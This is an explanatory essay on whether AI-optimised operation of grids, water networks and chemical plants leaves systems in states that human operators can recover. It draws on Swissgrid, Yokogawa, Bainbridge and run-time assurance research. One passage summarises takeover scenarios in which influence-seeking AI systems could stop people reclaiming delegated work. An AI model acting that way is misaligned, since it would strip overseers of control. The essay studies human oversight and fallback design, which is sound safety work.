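# Whether AI-optimised operation leaves infrastructure in states people cannot take over

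## Automatic control, safety margins and taking over by hand

Companies that run power grids, water networks and chemical plants have long left most moment-to-moment work to automatic controllers. In the last few years a handful have also given authority to AI, meaning software that has learned from past data, or by trial and error in a simulator, how to choose equipment settings. When such software stops, the pumps, valves and switches stay where it left them rather than returning to where a person would have put them, and a person or another system has to carry on from there.

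In an invented example, a water company lets an AI controller decide when to pump water up to a tank above a town. Electricity is expensive in the early evening, so the controller has let the tank run down to 1,500 of its 6,000 cubic metres, with one pump running and a refill planned for ten o'clock. At six the controller crashes. The running pump keeps delivering 500 cubic metres an hour while the town draws 900, and the second pump stays off. The last 500 cubic metres must stay in the tank to maintain pressure in the pipes, so the usable 1,000 will run out in two and a half hours. The pumps and pipes still work, and perhaps no alarm has sounded. The people on duty have to notice that the controller has stopped, work out that the tank is low because of a plan that nobody is now carrying out, and start the second pump before half past eight.

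### Setpoints, configurations and margins

A setpoint is the value a controller has to hold, such as a pressure of 4 bar in a water main or a level in a tank. The configuration is the arrangement of equipment in use, such as which pumps are running or which power lines connect to which busbars (the heavy conductors in a substation where lines meet). Operators usually have a reference configuration, the standard arrangement that they know well and that engineers have studied and written procedures for. An optimiser may well move away from it, since another arrangement is often cheaper at a given hour.

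Margin is the distance between the present state and the limit at which equipment is damaged, trips (disconnects itself) or becomes unstable. On a power line, it is the difference between the present current and the current at which the line overheats. In the tank, where the limit is the level at which pressure fails, it was 1,000 cubic metres. Margin costs money because it is capacity that somebody paid for and is not using. Software told to cut costs will therefore reduce margin wherever its constraints allow, as will a person given the same instructions, though usually less precisely.

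Grid operators must maintain one kind of safety margin under the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single major component. Suppose a city's only supply is two identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts. Together they could deliver 2,000 megawatts, but if one failed at that load, the other would have to carry double its rating, so N-1 limits the pair to 1,000. Checking a real grid means computing the flows after each possible loss, which takes thousands of calculations. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator of most of the Texas grid, its calculation takes so long that staff have to limit the scope of what they study in real time.

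When engineers apply the N-1 criterion, they mostly study the loss of lines, transformers and generators. They do not normally study the loss of the software that picked the operating point, so a grid can fully satisfy N-1 and still be difficult for people to run when they have just lost that software.

The last distinction is whether the software has authority to act on its own. In advisory use, the software proposes an action, such as starting a second pump, and an operator approves it. In closed-loop control, the software starts the pump itself. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) draws a similar line between "passive" and "active" AI. (Operational technology is the computing that monitors and controls physical equipment.) The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with American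 partners and agencies from six other countries. The agencies advise caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them, and they want owners to limit active control that has no human in the loop.

### What keeps running when the AI stops

An AI controller is rarely the only thing controlling a plant. It sits among older layers, and most of them carry on without it.

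| Layer | What it does | Example | When an AI optimiser stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection devices | Disconnect equipment that is about to suffer damage | A relay that opens a line's circuit breaker | Keep working |
| Basic regulators | Hold a setpoint | A pump drive that keeps pressure at 4 bar | Hold the last setpoint, or move to a preset default |
| Supervisory optimisation | Picks the setpoints and the configuration | A schedule for pumps and tanks | Ceases, unless an older program takes its place |
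| Operator | Watches, approves, intervenes | A control-room shift | Has to do the optimiser's work or find something that can |

Engineers often sort the same equipment by its place in the network instead, using the Purdue model. The model runs from sensors and actuators at level 0, through local controllers and control-room systems, to office computers at levels 4 and 5. CISA places predictive machine learning mainly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models mainly at levels 4 and 5. Most of the uses it lists at the lower levels are for monitoring or advice, such as spotting anomalies, predicting when a machine will need maintenance and making recommendations to an operator.

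Where AI does act on equipment, it usually takes over the supervisory layer, which was already partly automatic. ERCOT, for example, has for years dispatched power stations with conventional optimisation software, which solves an explicit set of equations and does not use machine learning. Even with this software, ERCOT reports that some errors in the input data could go undetected for more than six months. It traces most anomalies in its market prices to such errors.

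The lower layers keep working when the AI is lost, but this is reassuring only up to a point. Protection saves equipment by taking it out of service. For example, a relay that trips an overloaded line prevents damage to that line but pushes its load onto neighbouring ones. A basic regulator keeps holding its setpoint, which may no longer be suitable two hours later. Regulators can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they reach the limit of their range, an effect known as masking. A system without its optimiser can therefore appear stable for a while, and how long depends on the state in which the optimiser left it.

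### Reasons for a handover, and the time it takes

A handover passes control from the AI to a person or another controller, and it can happen for three reasons. First, the AI may crash, lose its data or start sending absurd values, and staff may get no warning. Second, it may detect conditions outside the range it can handle and signal for someone to take over, in which case it can often keep the system steady while a person prepares. Third, people may switch it off because they distrust it, perhaps after a suspected intrusion or because its actions look wrong. They then have the advantage of choosing the moment, but they cannot rely on the software's report of the plant's state, and if they suspect sabotage they cannot leave it running while they prepare.

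CISA asks owners to set thresholds at which a plant defaults to its non-AI systems, and to include in their incident plans steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. It does not specify how long such a step may take.

People can take over from the AI if the time available is longer than the time required. The time available is how long the system stays within its limits after the AI stops acting, if nobody intervenes. The time required is how long the people on duty need to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the time the equipment takes to respond.

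In the example, the time available was 150 minutes. Suppose the shift needs 20 minutes to notice the problem, 25 to understand it, 10 to decide what to do, and 35 to send someone to the pumping station and bring the second pump up to speed. That takes 90 minutes, so the town keeps its water. If the controller had let the tank fall to 1,000 cubic metres before it crashed, only 500 would have remained above the minimum. The time available would have been 75 minutes, and the same staff with the same equipment would have been 15 minutes too late. Letting the tank fall that far would have used more of the margin, but it would also have saved the company a little money on every evening when the controller did not crash.

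### Where AI acts and where it advises

The clearest example of closed-loop authority on a national grid comes from Switzerland, where Swissgrid runs the high-voltage network and must balance generation and consumption to keep the frequency at 50 hertz. It corrects unforeseen deviations with control energy, which it buys on a special market (Swissgrid 2026). It can use replacement reserve (RR), which is the cheapest on average, manually activated reserve (mFRR), which costs more, or automatically activated reserve (aFRR), which responds fastest and costs the most. For decades, control room staff decided how much of each to use.

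Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* describes an AI tool that makes that decision. The tool forecasts the imbalance, picks the most favourable product and activates it "fully automatically". It uses mFRR first to keep aFRR for critical situations. The system operator "maintains an overview", which, according to Swissgrid's longer account of the project, means that staff regularly check and categorise the results. At a meeting with market participants in November 2025, Swissgrid reported that the software performs 96% of balancing activations (slides, *BGM Partner Meeting 2025*, 2025). Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2025*, however, describes the tool as only supporting operations and "making recommendations". The 96% figure suggests fairly strongly that this wording is out of date or overcautious, and that control is closed-loop for this one task.

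The Autopilot does only one task, though, which is to call on energy that power stations have already offered to sell. Swissgrid does not describe it as having any authority over lines, transformers or voltages, so it does not change how the grid is configured.

The first version of the tool, which only gave advice, went live in May 2024. The control room hardly used it, partly because consulting it took too much time. Swissgrid placed interns in the control centre to increase its use, and the automated version followed between January and May 2025. This lack of time may help explain why companies move from advisory tools to automation. It also weakens human approval as a safeguard, because the person approving each action needs time to check it, and on busy shifts the Swiss operators often had too little.

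The software's forecasts of the imbalance were off by 51 megawatts on average, against 81 for the human operators. With better forecasts it could commit earlier to the slower, cheaper reserves. On Swissgrid's figures, it used about a quarter more of these (RR and mFRR) than the operators did and over a quarter less of the fast reserve (aFRR). It also made slightly more counter-activations, which are purchases in the opposite direction to undo an error. The company projected a 23% fall in annual costs and told its partners that the Autopilot could take the "riskier, but economically optimal path". The risk here is buying the wrong amount of energy ahead of time, which is quite different from reducing safety margins by running lines hotter. By using less of the fast reserve, the software may even leave more of it free for an emergency.

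We can only infer what would happen if the Autopilot stopped on a cloudy spring afternoon. The automatic reserve would presumably keep responding, and staff would go back to choosing the slower products by hand. Swissgrid concedes that the real-time complexity exceeds what people can analyse, but the problem it names is that they cannot guarantee the cheapest choice every time. An extra 30 megawatts of average forecast error is small compared with 959 megawatts, the largest imbalance in the Swiss area in the first half of 2025. It therefore seems that people could recover from this state. However, the error could be much larger than average in the worst quarter of an hour, and staff who have left 96% of the activations to software since 2025 will get less practice than their predecessors did.

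A new price mechanism has also caused trouble. Since January 2026 it has rewarded balance groups, the market participants who must match their schedules to actual flows, for deviating in ways that help the whole grid. They may now correct an imbalance at the same time as the Autopilot, which then overshoots. Before the change, Swissgrid expected "fundamental challenges" because the model needed two years of historical data and could not predict how people would react to a rule that did not yet exist. It proposed combining the old model with one trained on recent data, and adding monitoring, alarms and joint training for staff. A program can keep running in this situation without detecting a fault, so someone has to notice that its results have become worse.

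Swissgrid still has good reason to keep the Autopilot running. It reports that procurement costs fell from 684.5 million francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025, and attributes the fall partly to the Autopilot and partly to better procurement processes (Swissgrid, 2026).

The best-known case in the chemical industry dates from January and February 2022, when an AI controlled part of a distillation column for 35 days at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant now belongs to ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber. Yokogawa, which sells control systems, and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, which uses reinforcement learning: the software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Engineers trained it on a simulator, then had operators type in the valve positions it proposed, and finally connected it to the valves. In March 2023, after almost a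 year of further testing, the two companies announced its formal adoption. Yokogawa (2023) put the saving in steam at 40% compared with manual control. *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated Yokogawa page of interviews with the plant's staff, reports that the system is still in routine use. All of this comes from the vendor or from a joint statement with its customer, and when one of the staff puts the model's reliability at 100%, the figure expresses confidence rather than a test result.

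According to the interviews, operators telephoned a manager several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff were not worried about stopping it, since the plant has separate safety instrumentation and they could return to "normal DCS operation" (the DCS is the distributed control system that runs the rest of the plant).

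In Yokkaichi, however, going back to normal operation means going back to hand control. The AI there moves two valves directly instead of sitting in the supervisory layer and choosing setpoints for a regulator below it. The company chose those valves because the DCS had never managed to control them and experienced operators had to do it by hand. One of the operators said that they "cannot operate two valves at the same time" as the AI does. This is probably tolerable because the software's job is narrow. It keeps the liquid in one column within 5% of a target level, so if it stops, it should leave the column close to where the operators would want it anyway.

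Yokogawa (2025) announced a newer installation with a wider scope, in which several coordinated AI agents directly control the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa connected the agents to the existing control system in a way meant to keep that system's safety functions. The company reports early savings of 10 to 15% in steam and in amine, the solvent that absorbs the gas, and also lists "a significant decrease in operator manual intervention" as a benefit. The evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa made the announcement.

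Elsewhere, AI mostly advises operators or has a smaller role, such as forecasting. ERCOT, whose grid serves more than 27 million customers, reported in August 2025 that it used machine learning to forecast how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, and that it was developing a tool to detect price anomalies. Its review mentions real-time advice to operators only as a possible future use. ERCOT says uptake has been slow partly because it is difficult to explain how the models reach their results.

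An earlier survey had similar results. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, had 109 respondents in late 2022 and early 2023, 58 of them system operators. The uses it selected for their maturity and interest to the industry included forecasting renewable output, sorting alarms and inspecting equipment from images, as well as assessing grid security and managing congestion. The survey predates the Swiss Autopilot, and practice may have changed since.

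Aker BP's Yggdrasil oil and gas project in the North Sea aims for start-up at the press of a single button. But Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the project's control systems, writes in POWER that AI there will give recommendations to planners and operators, and that fully autonomous operation remains "a long-term vision". Koch has a commercial reason to overstate what the technology can do, which makes his modest claim more believable.

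### Two conditions for taking over

Two of Yggdrasil's three platforms will normally have nobody on board, and a control room on shore in Stavanger will operate them. One condition for taking over such a platform by hand is having people who can reach the equipment, controls that work without the software, and skills that have survived disuse. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode those skills. An owner can also lose the access, controls and skills without using any AI, by cutting staff or removing handwheels from valves.

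The other condition is about the state of the system. A plant may have a full shift of experienced operators and a working manual control for every valve, and the AI may still stop at a point where they need twenty minutes to act and have four. An unmanned pumping station may come to rest in a condition that stays safe for days, long enough for someone to drive there. The dispute over AI-optimised infrastructure is about this second condition. It is met if the staff on duty, with the tools they would still have, can bring the system from the state in which the AI left it to a stable one without breaking a limit. The states that meet it make up what one can call the human-recoverable envelope. The system has to be inside that envelope whenever the software might stop, not just on average, because nobody chooses when a crash happens.

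Swissgrid and ENEOS Materials have probably stayed well within the range where operators can take over by hand, because each has given its software little control. Their experience is therefore weak evidence about taking over from an AI that controls a whole network. Most of what is known about such handovers comes from older automation and from simulation.

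## The case that AI-optimised operation removes the human fallback

Suppose a company does let an AI controller choose the setpoints and the configuration of a whole network. The pessimistic argument is that the staff could then lose the ability to take over, even if every manual control still worked and the AI made no mistakes until the moment it stopped. It has four premises:

1. An optimiser with instructions to cut costs spends margin, so the system reaches a limit sooner once the AI stops.
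2. The optimiser selects configurations that the operators have never run.
3. It masks growing faults, so nobody notices them until it can no longer compensate.
4. It tends to fail, or people switch it off, in abnormal conditions such as a storm or a cyberattack.

If all four are true, the person who takes over receives a system in a worse state, and has less time and less understanding, than if people had been running it.

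This argument combines claims from a psychologist, several safety researchers and a group of grid engineers. None of them states all four premises, and the engineers think good design can preserve the fallback. Some of the claims date from long before anyone proposed running a grid with machine learning.

### Why companies might spend the margin

A company can use better control to make a plant safer or to run it closer to its limits. If a boiler must stay below 100 bar, operators who can hold the pressure to within 5 bar will aim for 95. With an AI controller that can hold it to within 1 bar, the company could keep aiming for 95 and have a safer boiler. It could also aim for 99 and get more output, with no greater risk of exceeding 100 while the AI is running. But if the AI then stops, the operators must take over a boiler at 99 bar, and because they can hold it only to within 5 bar, the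 pressure could exceed 100.

According to the "law of stretched systems", companies will usually choose 99. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, the safety researcher Woods (2002) writes that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity", and that people use each improvement to work faster or more intensively. He credits the idea to earlier writers, including Hirschhorn, whose version was "As soon as there is some improvement, some new technology, we stretch it". Woods gives an example from a history of the Gulf War. Designers had meant much of the new military equipment to reduce operators' fatigue and simplify their tasks, but commanders used it to demand more of them.

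Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, describe how the stretching happens. Pressure to save money and effort moves an organisation towards the point where accidents begin. Only an accident reveals exactly where that point is, so the organisation sets itself a more cautious limit. Sooner or later someone crosses this limit without causing an accident. After enough such crossings, people treat the new position as normal, and the limit moves closer to the point where accidents begin.

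Cook and Rasmussen describe a large American hospital in which every bed was full. A patient could not leave the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. One patient in recovery was waiting for an intensive care bed, whose occupant was waiting for an ordinary ward bed, whose occupant was waiting for a relative to drive him home. The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks. In a half-empty hospital the relative's delay would have held up one discharge, but here it stopped work in the operating theatre, and the staff had few ways to get round it. They conclude that such tight coupling makes accidents larger and "harder to recover from", and they give sudden large power cuts as another example.

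Despite its name, the law describes a tendency. Cook and Rasmussen point to organisations that keep their limits fairly fixed, often under pressure from regulators, such as those in US commercial aviation and nuclear power. They also say there is little research on how these limits move. The Swiss Autopilot may be a small counterexample, since it relies less on the fast reserve than the operators did. Still, the law matters to the argument because it shifts attention from the algorithm to its owner. Even if an optimiser respects every constraint, the margin will shrink if the company loosens the constraints each time the optimiser does well.

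### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the rest of this case comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper about chemical plants and flight decks by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She writes that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation makes both jobs harder.

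She first cites laboratory studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

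The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, considers more variables and applies more exact criteria. For the same reasons, even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, a disagreement between the operator and the computer does not show which is wrong. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

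Machine learning may make the difficulty worse. Bainbridge had in mind computers that followed written rules, so an engineer with enough time could at least compare a decision with the rules. A controller that learned by trial and error may have no readable rules. But her argument that people cannot check the computer's decisions is stronger for whether a decision is the best one than for whether it is safe. The operator of the water tank may have no idea whether 1,500 cubic metres is the cheapest level for six in the evening, but can still work out that it leaves two and a half hours. Bainbridge's remedy was to make the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if this means giving up some of the optimisation.

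Operators also have to be able to take over. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. These skills fade without use, so someone who was an expert before automation may have become a beginner again. Such an operator has to wait to see what each action does, and if a reading looks wrong, will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake.

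When people have to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge argues that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. Automation tends to leave the operator out of practice, and busier because they have to correct the results of clumsy control as well as deal with the original fault.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge mentions that people who controlled a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act immediately after a sudden handover has minimal information. A plan that counts only the minutes needed to operate the valves leaves out this orientation time.

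She also supplied the premise about masking, warning that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. She wanted the automatic system to monitor the variables it was correcting for unusual movements, and to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

To keep operators able to take over, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would let the plant shut itself down. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene. Her paper combines a review of earlier studies with reasoning about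 their implications, and it has no figures on how often real takeovers failed.

Bainbridge describes an operator who is less prepared than before, but she does not claim that automation leaves the plant closer to its limits. For that claim, the pessimist has to add the law of stretched systems. The combination is worse than either problem alone, because a slower operator would also have less time to respond.

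### Unfamiliar configurations and bad days

The premise about unfamiliar configurations is newer and has less evidence behind it. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, gradually increasing the number of grid operators with AI. The grid performed well at first, but beyond a certain number its performance began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected moves. This is evidence that AI may do things that other operators find hard to follow. But the operators were simulated, and they were responding to their neighbours' decisions, not taking over from an AI that had stopped.

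RAND also warns that an AI might make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that its training data did not cover well, and that people might be unable to understand its reasoning or fix the problem. This supports the premise that AI fails in abnormal conditions, but a faulty software update can also stop a controller in normal ones.

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), from the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, comes closest to a full statement of the argument. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues write that grids are moving from fairly predictable behaviour to a mixture of choices, such as the changing demand of data centres, that people can no longer process. They fear that this could "condition humans to not understand the system on which the AI depends". The remark is about the whole shift in how companies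 plan and run grids, of which AI controllers are only a part.

Stewart and colleagues also list more specific operational risks. Operators may be unable to interpret the AI's decisions, which would make them less effective in a crisis. Companies that rely on AI may do fewer manual checks, so hidden faults go unnoticed until they are critical. Models trained on past data may fail when grid conditions change, and the control system may lack a robust manual override. Staff may also lose the skills they would need if the AI became unavailable. Stewart and colleagues do not measure how likely these risks are. They come closest to the premise about margin in a table of possible failures, with an example in which operators train an autonomous controller to damp brief disturbances and their feedback gradually moves it "away from robust configurations".

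They do not conclude that people will be unable to take over. They put autonomous real-time control of the grid in their highest category of consequence, and recommend human supervision or approval for high-impact actions. They say high-consequence uses such as autonomous protection may need to be designed with fallback and manual provisions. They also say every system should have at least a manual override or an off-switch, and that using it should return operations smoothly to manual or traditional control.

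These are sensible requirements, but switching off the AI does not refill a tank that has run low. The engineers also want the AI to hand control to people or to a simpler rule-based backup when it has low confidence in its output, and they compare this to an autopilot returning control to the pilots in a complex situation. If a person receives control, it comes just when Bainbridge expected the operator to be least prepared.

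### Dependence on AI across a whole society

Some writers on the risks of advanced AI make a similar claim about society as a whole. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe in two parts, neither of which begins with one powerful system suddenly seizing control. In the first, machine learning makes society better at pursuing whatever it can measure, and this slowly goes wrong. In the second, training produces AI systems that seek influence, and society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together.

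Correlated failures matter for infrastructure even if no AI is pursuing a goal. A water company whose controller crashes can ask its neighbours for tankers and experienced staff. But if the neighbours use the same software and it fails everywhere at the same time, they will need those tankers and staff themselves.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people might eventually be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI. They would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. A network that nobody can run by hand is an example of the first reason, and none of the four premises depends on the second. Christiano was describing what failure would look like, but he wrote in the comments under the 2019 post that his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough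 to avoid catastrophe.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, institutions will depend less on human participation and become less responsive to human interests, and that people may lose the ability to change course. They do not assume that AI systems seek power. A utility that has dismissed its operators would be a small example. Neither work contains much about how long a pump or a power line stays within its limits, so they make the argument more consequential without adding evidence for its premises.

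### Which premises the conclusion depends on

Each premise either shortens the time available for people to take over or lengthens the time they need, and they fail when the total effect is large enough. The argument can therefore hold even if one premise is false. The water company example illustrates this, again with invented figures.

This time the controller has left 1,000 usable cubic metres in the tank, where operators working by hand would have kept 2,400. A heatwave has raised the town's demand from 900 to 1,100 cubic metres an hour. A buried pipe is leaking another 200 an hour, which has gone unnoticed for weeks because the controller has made up for it by pumping longer at night. The valves are in an arrangement nobody on duty has seen before, which adds 30 minutes to the 90 the staff would otherwise need. One pump is delivering 500 cubic metres an hour, and the other is large enough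 to stop the tank's level from falling if the staff start it in time.

| Situation when the AI stops | Time available (minutes) | Time required (minutes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 75 | 120 | 45 minutes too late |
| The AI has kept the normal margin | 180 | 120 | 60 minutes to spare |
| The configuration is familiar | 75 | 90 | 15 minutes too late |
| Staff have already found and repaired the leak | 100 | 120 | 20 minutes too late |
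| There is no heatwave | 100 | 120 | 20 minutes too late |

If people had been running the system by hand during the same heatwave, and had noticed and repaired the leak, they would have had 240 minutes for a task that took 90. That margin of 150 minutes is far larger than any in the table. A reader can therefore reject any one premise and still accept a weaker version of the argument, that AI makes recovery slower and less certain but not impossible.

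The strong version, in which the staff are too late, is easier to refute. With these figures, it fails if the AI keeps the normal margin. It also fails if the AI reduces the margin but the configuration is familiar and there is no leak or heatwave, because the staff would have 150 minutes and need 90. Other figures would give other results, and a large enough hidden leak could empty even a well-filled tank before anyone understood the problem. Bad weather differs from the other three factors because it would also trouble a company that had never used AI. It matters here because it may stop the AI when people are least able to replace it.

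The comparison with people who had run the system themselves also assumes that they could have done so, which is plausible for a water tank but less clear for a modern grid. Stewart and colleagues worry about operators losing understanding, but they also warn that unaided human reasoning will become insufficient for real-time control as grids grow more complex. If they are right, some of the human fallback would disappear even if companies stopped installing AI.

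The example makes two further assumptions that are easy to miss. The first is that nobody set the controller to keep more water in the tank, although that would have required only one extra constraint. The second is that the town relies on a person to start the second pump, although a float switch could start it as soon as the water fell too low.

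## The case that AI can be kept to states people can recover

Engineers who think people can remain able to take over would start with the constraint that the water company left out. They can accept that an optimiser uses up margin wherever it is allowed to. They would work out how much margin the staff on duty would need if the AI stopped, and prevent the AI from using that much.

### A floor for the tank

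A smaller tank, again with invented figures, shows what this involves. It holds 3,000 cubic metres, and the level must stay above 5%, or 150 cubic metres. The town draws at most 360 cubic metres an hour, and if the pumps stop, the staff need 90 minutes to restart them. In that time the tank could lose 540 cubic metres, or 18% of its capacity, so the AI has to keep the level above 23%.

A schedule that only minimises cost lets the tank fall to 8% before the cheap night-time electricity begins. If the AI and the pumps stop at that moment, the tank holds 90 cubic metres above the minimum, which gives the staff 15 minutes to act.

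The tank holds 450 cubic metres between the 8% and 23% levels. With the floor in place, the company has to pump that water at the higher electricity rate instead of waiting for the lower one. Pumping takes 0.4 kWh per cubic metre and the rates differ by 0.10 euros per kWh, so the floor costs 18 euros each time the tank cycles, or about 6,600 euros a year at one cycle a day. The floor raises the time available from 15 minutes to 90. Other plants would pay far more for the same protection, because their unused capacity is worth more than a few hundred cubic metres of water.

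### The general rule

The floor at 23% is the edge of this tank's human-recoverable envelope. For a general definition, let L be the set of states within the plant's limits, S the set of stable conditions that operators can maintain for as long as they need to, and T the time required. A state belongs to the envelope if two things hold under every disturbance that the engineers expect:

- If the AI stops and nobody acts, the system stays in L for the whole of T.
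- From wherever it has drifted by then, the operators have actions available that bring it to S without leaving L.

The tank meets the first condition at any level above 23%. It meets the second if the pumps, once running, can deliver more than 360 cubic metres an hour.

The AI may take an action only if the next state will still be inside the envelope, even after the worst expected disturbance. Suppose the controller decides every 15 minutes, the tank holds 750 cubic metres and the pumps are off. Leaving them off until the next decision could drain 90 cubic metres and bring the tank down to 660, below the floor of 690. The controller therefore has to start a pump now, however expensive electricity is.

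If the pump fails to start, the AI has no permitted action left and has to hand over to the staff. The tank still holds 600 cubic metres above its minimum, so the staff have 100 minutes for a job that takes 90. An alarm at the 5% limit would sound when they had no time left.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

Control engineers have used a similar rule for decades, though their fallback is usually a second computer. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes the design, known as Simplex. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, summarises it as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The high-performance controller may be too complex for anyone to verify, so a controller simple enough to trust takes over before the complex one can put the system in a state that the simple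 one could not recover from.

Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. A company can safely use a fast sorting program that nobody has proved correct, provided it checks each result and has a slow, proven program to re-sort the list if the result is wrong. This works because a wrong list does no harm until somebody uses it. In a physical plant, the check has to come before the action and predict its consequences, because water that has left a tank is gone.

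*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula:

u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and u_b otherwise.

Here u_des is the action the main controller proposes, u_b is the backup's action, and u_act is the action the plant receives. Run-time assurance is the general name for checking a controller's actions this way while it operates. When the main controller has learned its behaviour, researchers also use the term shielding for methods in which a separate component blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated safety rule.

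The formula does not specify how a computer can tell whether the next state is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a method that tests one state at a time. The computer predicts the state the proposed action would lead to, then simulates the backup controller from there for a fixed number of steps. It allows the action only if the simulated plant stays within its limits throughout and ends in a region where the backup can keep it.

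To apply this to a human fallback, engineers would have to simulate a shift of operators instead of a backup controller. They would simulate the plant under the worst expected disturbance, with no intervention for as long as operators need to take over, and then apply the steps in the written procedure. This calculation is much rougher, because operators don't follow a formula that gives one definite action for each state, as a backup controller does.

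Simplex is attractive mainly because nobody has to prove anything about the AI. Stewart and colleagues warn that there is no standard way to test whether an AI is safe for a grid under all scenarios. A company that uses Simplex has to test the checker and the fallback instead of the AI, which may be very difficult for a large infrastructure network but does not require looking inside a neural network.

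### When a pilot can still abort a landing

Aviation researchers have calculated something close to a human-recoverable envelope. A pilot may have to break off a landing at any time before touchdown and climb away, which is called a go-around. In *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing* (2002), Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues calculated the largest set of states from which a large airliner landing under automatic control could both land safely and go around safely. They wanted to check whether the cockpit display gave the pilot enough information to choose between the two.

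The calculation works backwards from the states outside the aircraft's limits, such as those where it is too slow or descending too steeply. It removes every state from which the aircraft would end up outside those limits whatever the autopilot did. Oishi and colleagues did this for landing and for the go-around, and kept the states that remained after both calculations.

The two sets differ because each manoeuvre has its own limits. In the final phase of landing, the model allowed speeds from about 56 to 87 metres a second. For the go-around, the minimum rose to about 64, because the pilot sets the flaps to a smaller angle and the wing then needs more speed. An aircraft at 60 metres a second could therefore be landing safely but be too slow to abort safely. Similarly, an AI controller could be keeping a plant within its limits in a state where nobody else could do so.

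In that model, the flaps changed as soon as the go-around began. Members of the group later let the modelled pilot gain speed before changing the flaps, which made the region from which a go-around was safe considerably larger. The aircraft was the same, so an owner may be able to enlarge the set of states people can recover from by improving the procedure, without restricting the optimiser.

In *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation*, Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues applied the method to landing a DC9-30. They proposed a filter that intervenes only when the aircraft nears the edge of the controllable set, so that ordinary controllers could optimise for performance or passenger comfort everywhere else. A similar filter would let an AI optimise a water network while the network is well inside its own controllable set.

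In both of these studies, however, the autopilot goes on working. The pilot makes certain choices, such as when to begin a go-around, and the automation is assumed to keep flying the aircraft competently. Matni and Oishi, in *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control*, came closer to the problem of human control by letting a person and the automation push on the same system at the same time. They defined three kinds of state:

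- In a safe state, the automation can keep the system within its limits whatever the person does, up to a certain strength of input.
- In a marginally safe state, it can do so if the person leaves the controls alone.
- In a recoverably safe state, the person may have to help.

Their simplest example amounts to a cart on a track that ends 5 metres from the centre. The cart is 4 metres out and moving outwards at 3 metres a second, and the automation can slow it by 3 metres a second every second. The automation alone needs 1.5 metres to stop the cart, so the cart runs off the end. If the person also brakes, equally hard, the cart stops after 0.75 metres, so the state is recoverably safe.

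But "recoverably safe" is a weaker condition than being inside a human-recoverable envelope, because it relies on the automation still working. If the automation had failed, the person would need the same 1.5 metres to stop the cart, plus another 1.5 metres for a reaction time of half a second. At that speed, the person could take over safely only if the cart was within 2 metres of the centre. An owner who borrows these methods has to leave the AI out of the calculation and include the person's reaction time.

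### Google's cooling controller

The best-known industrial example of bounded AI control is from 2018, when Google gave an AI direct control of the cooling in several data centres. An earlier version had only made recommendations, which managers could accept or reject. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), that version cut energy use in those cooling systems by around 40%. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could work without their involvement. Staff in the Swiss control room later made much the same complaint about their advisory tool.

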